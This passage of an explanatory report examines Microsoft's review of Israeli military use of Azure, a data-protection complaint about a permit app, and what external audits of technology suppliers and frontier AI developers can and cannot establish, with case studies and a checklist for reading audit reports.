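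- It will give employees more guidance on how the policies apply and when to refer a question upwards.
- It has opened a reporting channel, called Trusted Technology Review, for employees who think the company is developing or supplying technology against its own policies. They can report anonymously.

The periodic reviews address an obvious weakness, since the ministry's use of Azure grew rapidly after October 2023. The reporting channel may be even more useful, because some of The Guardian's sources were Microsoft insiders who evidently knew things the first review had missed. But insiders would have to trust the channel, and Access Now's joint letter alleges that employees who raised concerns about Israeli contracts often faced reprisals.

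Nothing in the plan lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores. Most of the plan has no public deadline, and Microsoft has promised only to share updates in its regular human rights reports. The stricter contract review may be tested early. Globes reported that the defence ministry wanted to renew its agreement with Microsoft at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale, after moving much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

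### What the critics dispute

Rights groups welcomed the suspension but thought the review was too narrow. The day after Smith's announcement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and three other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that years of reports about the occupation had given Microsoft ample reason to carry out heightened due diligence. Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had done so.

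Five groups wrote to Microsoft again in 2026 and asked for a reply by 15 May. In their letter, they listed several Israeli users of Azure that the review of Unit 8200 did not cover, including an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, the army's central computing unit, and a system called Rolling Stone that holds the Palestinian population registry and tracks movement. Much of this comes from press reports, and Microsoft has not confirmed the details. The groups also asked what business Microsoft still did with Unit 8200, whether it would consult the people affected, and how it would provide a remedy.

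The June summary left most of these questions open. Microsoft acknowledged that it still supplied the defence ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services, including translation, but did not list the services it had disabled. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the unit could do the same work through another subscription.

Employees who campaign as No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham. *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (HG, 2026) quotes their complaint that Microsoft cut "a single service to a single unit" and that its summary mentions data only in the Netherlands, although the reporters had also found some in Ireland and Israel. Microsoft says it disabled several subscriptions and services, which is more than the first point describes. The second point is fair, but Microsoft presented the Dutch storage as an example of its evidence,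 so it may have found more. The group rejects all work with the Israeli military, so no review could have satisfied it.

In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), a coalition of legal organisations warned Microsoft that its services to Israel could expose it to civil and criminal claims for complicity. The coalition sent a second warning on 7 December 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services Likely Contributing Substantially* (2026), it wants Microsoft to keep its promise to publish the full factual findings and to open an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts. Microsoft said in August 2025 that it would share the review's factual findings, but it has published only two, that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and that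 it used AI services. The demand for the full findings therefore seems justified, whatever the merits of the coalition's legal argument.

Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 for an assessment of how well the company's human rights checks work, as reported in The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a related proposal on the risks of data centres in countries with human rights concerns, which was due for a vote on 8 December 2026.

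### The complaint about a permit app

On 7 December 2026, the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum and the campaign group Ekō asked the data protection authority in the Netherlands to investigate Microsoft's part in running Al Munasseq ("the coordinator"). Palestinians use this Israeli military app to apply for permits to work, travel or get medical care. Published accounts of the complaint don't identify a general-purpose AI model in the app, so the case is mainly about cloud hosting. As with the archive of calls, the difficulty is that Microsoft hosts a system whose contents it says it does not inspect.

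The complaint relies on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower. Two articles describe its main claims: Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* and *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* from Joop, a Dutch broadcaster's opinion site.

| Claim | Basis | How far it has been checked |
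|---|---|---|
| Microsoft servers in the Netherlands process the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions | Technical logs from the whistleblower | Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records and confirmed it |
| Permit holders must send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank | The complaint | The Israeli authorities have not specifically denied it, but call the app voluntary |
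| One module carries out face recognition | The complaint, which calls this likely | An inference |
| The app could track people round the clock or help someone break into their phones | A separate technical review | The groups describe this as a capability, not as proven use |
| The app shares data with Israeli intelligence agencies | The groups' allegation | No published confirmation |

Nimrod Adam, a technologist at Amnesty's Security Lab, said the data "consistently show" that Microsoft's cloud services in the Netherlands handle requests for a range of the app's functions, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). This doesn't establish what Israeli officials do with the information, and Amnesty is not a neutral party, since it signed both joint letters to Microsoft. But Microsoft could easily have disputed a claim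 about where its own servers are, and its published reply did not.

In that reply, a spokesperson told Anadolu that Microsoft took the allegations seriously, would investigate them and would answer regulators' questions. The spokesperson added that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons", but that all customers must follow its terms. The 2026 joint letter had already given Microsoft some notice of the problem by naming the app and describing the privacy concerns. The June summary does not mention it.

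The Israeli agency that operates the app told Politico that it was "entirely voluntary" and that people could get every service in other ways. The complainants say Palestinians have to use it. This should be fairly easy to settle, for example by having applicants request permits without the app and recording what happens.

Unlike Covington, the regulators don't depend on Microsoft for a fee, and they can order the company to provide information and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion based on its 2025 revenue. About a week before the Dutch complaint, Ireland's regulator said it was waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about parts of the app in Irish data centres. The groups want the two authorities to work together. If the regulators want to examine the data, they may need to act quickly because, according to the Irish council, the military began moving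 its intercepted calls out of Europe the day after journalists revealed where they were.

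## What external audits can and cannot establish

Covington examined Microsoft's business records to find out whether one customer had broken the company's terms. Other outsiders test models, review a company's procedures or study how its products affect people. People call all of this "auditing", but the different kinds support very different conclusions. For example, a test showing that a model refuses harmful requests is no evidence that the officials who use it comply with their contract.

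### Types of external examination

| Type | Question | Evidence and access | Standard | Publication | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | How does the model behave under test? | Test results from the versions the developer supplies | A capability threshold or a rule of conduct | Often on terms agreed with the developer | This version did not do X in these tests |
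| Process audit | Does the company have sound procedures and follow them? | Policies, interviews and sample cases, minus whatever the company withholds | A code the company has accepted | Usually a public summary of a confidential report | The company followed its procedures in these cases |
| Human rights impact assessment | Whom could the product harm, and what should the company do? | Policies, and interviews with staff, experts and people at risk | The UN Guiding Principles | Usually the company's choice | These people face these risks, and the company is involved to this degree |
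| Lawyer-led investigation | Did a particular event happen, and did it break a particular rule? | Emails, contracts, accounts and interviews that the client makes available | The client's own rules, or a law | The client's choice | The records support this allegation, or fail to |
| Outside investigation without consent | What has the company not disclosed? | Leaks, tenders, former staff and technical traces | The investigator's choice | The investigator's choice | These documents show that this happened |

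Even within one type of audit, methods differ in what they can detect. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests can find scoring mistakes, while those who review the design can notice that a test measures the wrong thing. Reviewing the design won't reveal errors made while running the test.

#### A process audit

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, runs the longest-established process audit in this field. Its assessors examine how member companies respond to government demands for user data or content removal. Under the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), each company picks its assessor from an accredited pool and negotiates the price. The company may also draft most of the answers and the case studies, of which there are usually eight, and the assessor then checks them.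 GNI's board decides whether the company is "making a good faith effort" and improving over time.

All 11 companies assessed in the 2021–2022 round passed, after 114 interviews and a review of 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). A pass is evidence of effort, but a company that makes an effort can still comply with harmful demands. The standard also fits the ministry example poorly, because the main risk there is how a government uses a product it has bought. GNI does encourage equipment makers, which rarely receive government demands, to choose cases about how they vet government customers before a sale.

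The first full assessments, published in January 2014, had a much larger gap. GNI's board found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant, but Human Rights Watch (2014), which sat on the board, acknowledged that neither the board nor the assessors could examine national security requests of the kind that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed. These requests were what most concerned the public, but US law barred the companies from disclosing some of them. According to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the companies also withheld material as trade secrets or under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers.

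#### A human rights impact assessment

Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) covered sales to US police and immigration authorities. Microsoft commissioned and paid for the assessment after shareholders raised concerns. The law firm interviewed more than 50 people, including 11 senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations. Shareholders had wanted military customers included, but the firm left them out after Microsoft objected that the scope would be too broad. The firm also did not read any specific government contracts. It disclosed both exclusions and the objections to them.

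Foley Hoag found no evidence that Microsoft "causes" human rights harm. A software supplier rarely causes a wrongful arrest itself, so the harder question is whether Microsoft contributed to any harm. Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* objects that the assessors didn't use the UN's guidance for technology companies when they judged Microsoft to be "at most" directly linked to harm from Azure. Under that guidance, a company's design choices, its marketing or its failure to act on a known risk can all count towards contribution. Open MIC wasn't neutral, because it had helped develop the shareholders' resolution, but the guidance existed and was relevant.

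The assessment was more useful on products that Microsoft's consultants had helped build, such as a surveillance system for the New York police. For these products, Foley Hoag found a more concrete connection to harm and said Microsoft had at least a responsibility to reduce it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits of leading AI developers by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require auditors to have more access and rely less on the company's own claims.

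| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety documents, samples of logs, and interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
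| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and any process, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new ways to evade checks; compromised hardware supplies |

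The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

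Brundage works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes this kind of auditing, so he has an interest in the idea succeeding, although the proposal openly describes what each level would miss. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that AVERI plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor.

The levels are meant to reduce *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test a developer's public chatbot thoroughly while a government customer runs a special version in its own data centre. A system can also change after the audit, for example if someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. In the ministry example, an auditor who approved each function separately would miss that the functions together can produce the list of households.

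Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an *adverse inference* when a company refuses access without a good reason, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. That inference would be unfair if a secrecy law forced the refusal. In that case, the auditor should report that nobody examined the area, so that readers don't assume it passed.

### Whether an auditor would see what the customer does

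An auditor with AAL-2 access could learn a lot about customers whose activity the developer logs. A sample of logs might show that an account had searched for the same forty people every week. With AAL-3 access, the auditor could follow that lead through the rest of the developer's records.

A developer can't give an auditor records it doesn't have. If a service keeps no content, the auditor has no past searches to read. With Claude Gov, Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores. Even an AAL-4 auditor who had accounted for every chip and training run might not know what a ministry had asked its copy of a model to do.

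The proposal concentrates on developers of closed models and sets aside companies that only deploy other companies' models, which would exclude the vendor in the ministry example. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments as well. For the ministry, that would take access of a different kind:

| Further access | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Search logs, with each user's department | Who searched for whom, and whether the search concerned an assigned case |
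| Records of exports and connected databases | Whether officials copied the names into another system |
| A sample of the files, read by a cleared examiner | Whose information the ministry holds and how it was collected |
| Case decisions and removal orders | Whether officials acted on a search result |
| Interviews with officials, refugees and their lawyers | Uses that the records omit, and what happened to people afterwards |

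The vendor may be able to supply the first two, at least for its own software, but the ministry or a court would have to provide the removal orders. A vendor that wants this kind of audit should put it in the contract before the sale and name an examiner both sides accept. The examiner could work on the ministry's premises and take away only counts and anonymised examples, which would avoid creating another copy of the refugees' statements.

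### What "no evidence found" is worth

A review that finds no misuse should make misuse seem less likely. How much less depends on how likely the review was to find misuse if it existed.

Let *p* be the probability of misuse before the review, and *d* the probability that the review would detect misuse if there were any. Assume that it never raises a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the remaining probability of misuse is:

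*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the probability of misuse before a review, *p*, is 30%. If the review would detect misuse 40% of the time and finds none, the probability falls to 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20%. If it would detect misuse 90% of the time and finds none, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

For example, suppose 300 of a service's 1,000 customers are misusing it. The weaker review catches 120 of them and misses 180. It also clears the 700 other customers, so 180 of the 880 customers it clears are misusing the service. The stronger review clears 730 customers, of whom only 30 are misusing the service.

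An audit with good methods can still reveal little if its scope is narrow. Suppose reviewers would catch 90% of misuse in the offices they visit, but any misuse has only a 50% chance of being in those offices. Their overall chance of detecting it is 45%, and a clean result lowers the probability of misuse from 30% to 19%. That is hardly better than the weak review of everything. If any misuse would occur only in offices they don't visit, the probability stays at 30%.

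A second review helps only if it can detect misuse that the first would miss. Two clean results from independent reviews, each with a 40% chance of detecting misuse, would lower the probability of misuse to about 13%. If the second team reads the same invoices and misses the same things, the probability stays near 20%. The result also depends on how likely misuse seemed beforehand. If a credible leak had already raised the probability to 60%, one clean result from the weaker review would leave it at 47%.

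Audit reports rarely give a value for *d*, but auditors could estimate it. The vendor could set up several fake accounts that misuse the service in different ways, without telling the auditors which accounts are fake. The share of these accounts that the auditors find would be a rough estimate of *d*, provided the staged misuse resembles what a careful ministry would do.

### Three reviews of surveillance-related business

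#### Hikvision in Xinjiang

Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, won five police contracts in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale. In 2019 it hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a lawyer and former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the contracts. According to the one sentence of his conclusions that the company published, his team did not find that Hikvision had "knowingly or intentionally committed human rights abuses", entered the projects intending to do so, or acted in wilful disregard.

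A leaked recording of a talk Prosper gave in 2023 provided much more detail. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), he said his team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 line by line. The contract for Moyu county worried him most, because it identified Uyghurs as a group and called for surveillance of religious sites. He recalled telling Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company." His team did not consider Hikvision responsible, but thought it had missed warning signs. The Intercept (2023) quotes his remark that the contracts seemed to be "looking at groups and not isolated to a criminal".

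The published sentence may be accurate, but it addresses only what Hikvision knew and intended. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it also matters whether a company *should have known* about a risk, and by that standard the missed warning signs would have been the most important finding. Hikvision published so little that readers could not know the review had identified any missed signs. The company nevertheless kept citing Prosper's appointment as evidence that it took human rights seriously.

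IPVM, a trade publication about surveillance technology, investigated the same contracts without Hikvision's consent. Prosper said that the company had built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government would use them. But IPVM found in the company's financial disclosures that Hikvision had also agreed to operate the projects for between 11 and 21 years. The Moyu tender required face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. These documents don't prove what any executive intended, but they make it hard to believe that nobody at Hikvision knew what the cameras were for.

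#### AnyVision in the West Bank

In 2019 Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, invested in AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company. After news reports that AnyVision's technology was being used to watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington, which it hired again in 2025. PBS reported that the lawyers had to determine whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's principles, which opposed face recognition for mass surveillance. Their work included reviewing accounting records and visiting AnyVision's offices in Holon, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup accused of West Bank surveillance programme*.

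M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) said the available evidence "demonstrated" that the technology did not power, and had not powered, the alleged mass surveillance programme. It also said Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of Microsoft's principles. The first claim is much stronger because it requires evidence about what the Israeli authorities were doing. Accounts and an office visit could more easily support the second claim.

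Covington confirmed that border checkpoints used AnyVision's technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*. Scanning everyone at a checkpoint is arguably mass surveillance, so the lawyers' conclusion depended partly on how they defined that term.

Microsoft sold its stake anyway, explaining that a minority investor generally has too little oversight of how a company's technology is used. The sale was sensible because the audit covered only past uses and gave Microsoft no way to check later ones.

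Both Hikvision and Microsoft hired the lawyers who reviewed them. There is no public evidence that payment changed either result, but a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and seek payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. AFSC reported that Foley Hoag would design the structure of its Microsoft report together with the company but keep "editorial control" over the contents.

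#### Google and Project Nimbus

Before Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, Google asked the consultancy BSR to vet the deal. BSR recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military, according to internal documents described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google's own assessment warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how the customer used its software. Google also could not restrict which services and information the government moved to the cloud.

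The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Google has said that its contract with the Israeli government is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

BSR's assessment seems to have been good, since it identified the main risk before the sale. But Google could set the advice aside, and the public learned of it only through leaks. In a 2024 letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus*, the digital rights group EFF asked Google to publish any independent reviews or explain why it had not. Google does sometimes publish such work. According to its *Respecting rights*, it released a summary of BSR's assessment of a celebrity-recognition tool in 2019.

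The contract would also obstruct a later audit. It requires Google to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for access, and Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how the company checks whether surveillance and military customers contribute to human rights harm, because it considered its existing oversight sufficient. Because Google expected to see so little, an auditor could have tested its procedures but probably could not have found out what the Israeli military was doing.

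### What no audit of a supplier can settle

An audit describes only the period it covers. The ministry's service would have passed an audit during its first eighteen months, when officials used it only for casework. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions expire when its assumptions no longer hold. The ministry's vendor should therefore stop relying on the audit when parliament passes the new law or someone connects the address registers, even if the certificate is valid for another year.

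Secret deployments are a problem for auditors even when the company cooperates. The Nimbus documents describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with Google. A separate contract was to cover classified work. An auditor who interviewed every executive at Google's headquarters might learn nothing about either, because the executives might not know.

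An audit of one supplier also cannot rule out misuse elsewhere. A customer can split an operation between companies or move its data to a competitor, as Israel's defence ministry reportedly planned to do when Microsoft disabled some of the services it used. The supplier may then truthfully report that its service is no longer involved.

Establishing that a product contributed to a particular harm requires even more evidence. Suppose officers remove a family whose name appears both on the service's list and in a neighbour's complaint. The ministry's records might show which source the officers used, but not whether they would have found the family without the list. An auditor could give only an informed estimate of that.

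Courts, not auditors, decide legal guilt. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who reviewed parts of the Nimbus documents for The Intercept, said that an important question would be whether Google "knew or should have known" about the abuses. There is almost no precedent for holding a company complicit because it supplied software to a military that commits atrocities. An audit can't set that precedent, but it can produce evidence of what a company knew.

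That possibility gives companies a reason to have lawyers direct the work. Microsoft describes both of its 2025 internal inquiries as "attorney-directed". Working through lawyers can encourage employees to speak frankly and may let the company keep the findings out of court. Outside readers can't tell which purpose mattered more.

### Why audits can still be worthwhile

Audits can uncover faults, even if Hikvision's use of its review suggests that they can also provide cover. An auditor can test many controls without seeing a customer's content. In the ministry example, she could log in with a test account and try to search across cases, export 500 invented names or connect a dummy register. If any attempt worked, the vendor would have a fault to fix, whether or not officials had already exploited it. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers have found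 safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing their models.

Audits also create and preserve records. BSR's advice and Prosper's review had little visible effect at the time, but they later allowed the public to learn what each company had been told. An audit contract can require the company to keep logs, emails and drafts for a fixed period, which would help a regulator investigating two years later.

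The evidence that audits deter misuse is weaker. An engineer may refuse a request to connect a register if they expect an auditor to read it, and a salesperson may record the customer's purpose more honestly. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Deterrence presumably also depends on what follows a bad result. For example, GNI can expel a company that fails to meet its requirements, but a company that commissions a private review can ignore the findings.

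### A checklist for reading an audit report

- **What exact question did the auditors answer?** "Did the company intend harm?" and "Should it have known?" can have different answers.
- **What did they leave out?** Look for missing customers, countries, products and dates, and for who wanted them excluded.
- **Which standard did they use?** Check who chose it, how it defines terms such as "mass surveillance", and whether a stricter one would have changed the result.
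- **What did they actually see?** Customer content, business records and executives' statements support different conclusions.
- **What did they ask for and not get?** The report should give the reason for each refusal, such as privilege, trade secrets or a security clearance.
- **How did they choose their sample?** A company that picks its own cases can avoid the worst ones.
- **Whom did they interview?** Employees bound by secrecy and people harmed by the product may both be missing.
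- **Who paid them and who wrote the first draft?** Other work for the same client matters too.
- **Would these methods have found the misuse?** If the auditors give no estimate, compare their access with the records that the misuse would have left.
- **Does the report claim that nothing happened, or only that they found no evidence?** The first claim needs far more support.
- **Who decided what to publish?** Treat a company's one-sentence summary as the company's statement until the auditors release their own.
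- **What would make the conclusions out of date?** The report should name the events that require a new review and the person who has to order it.
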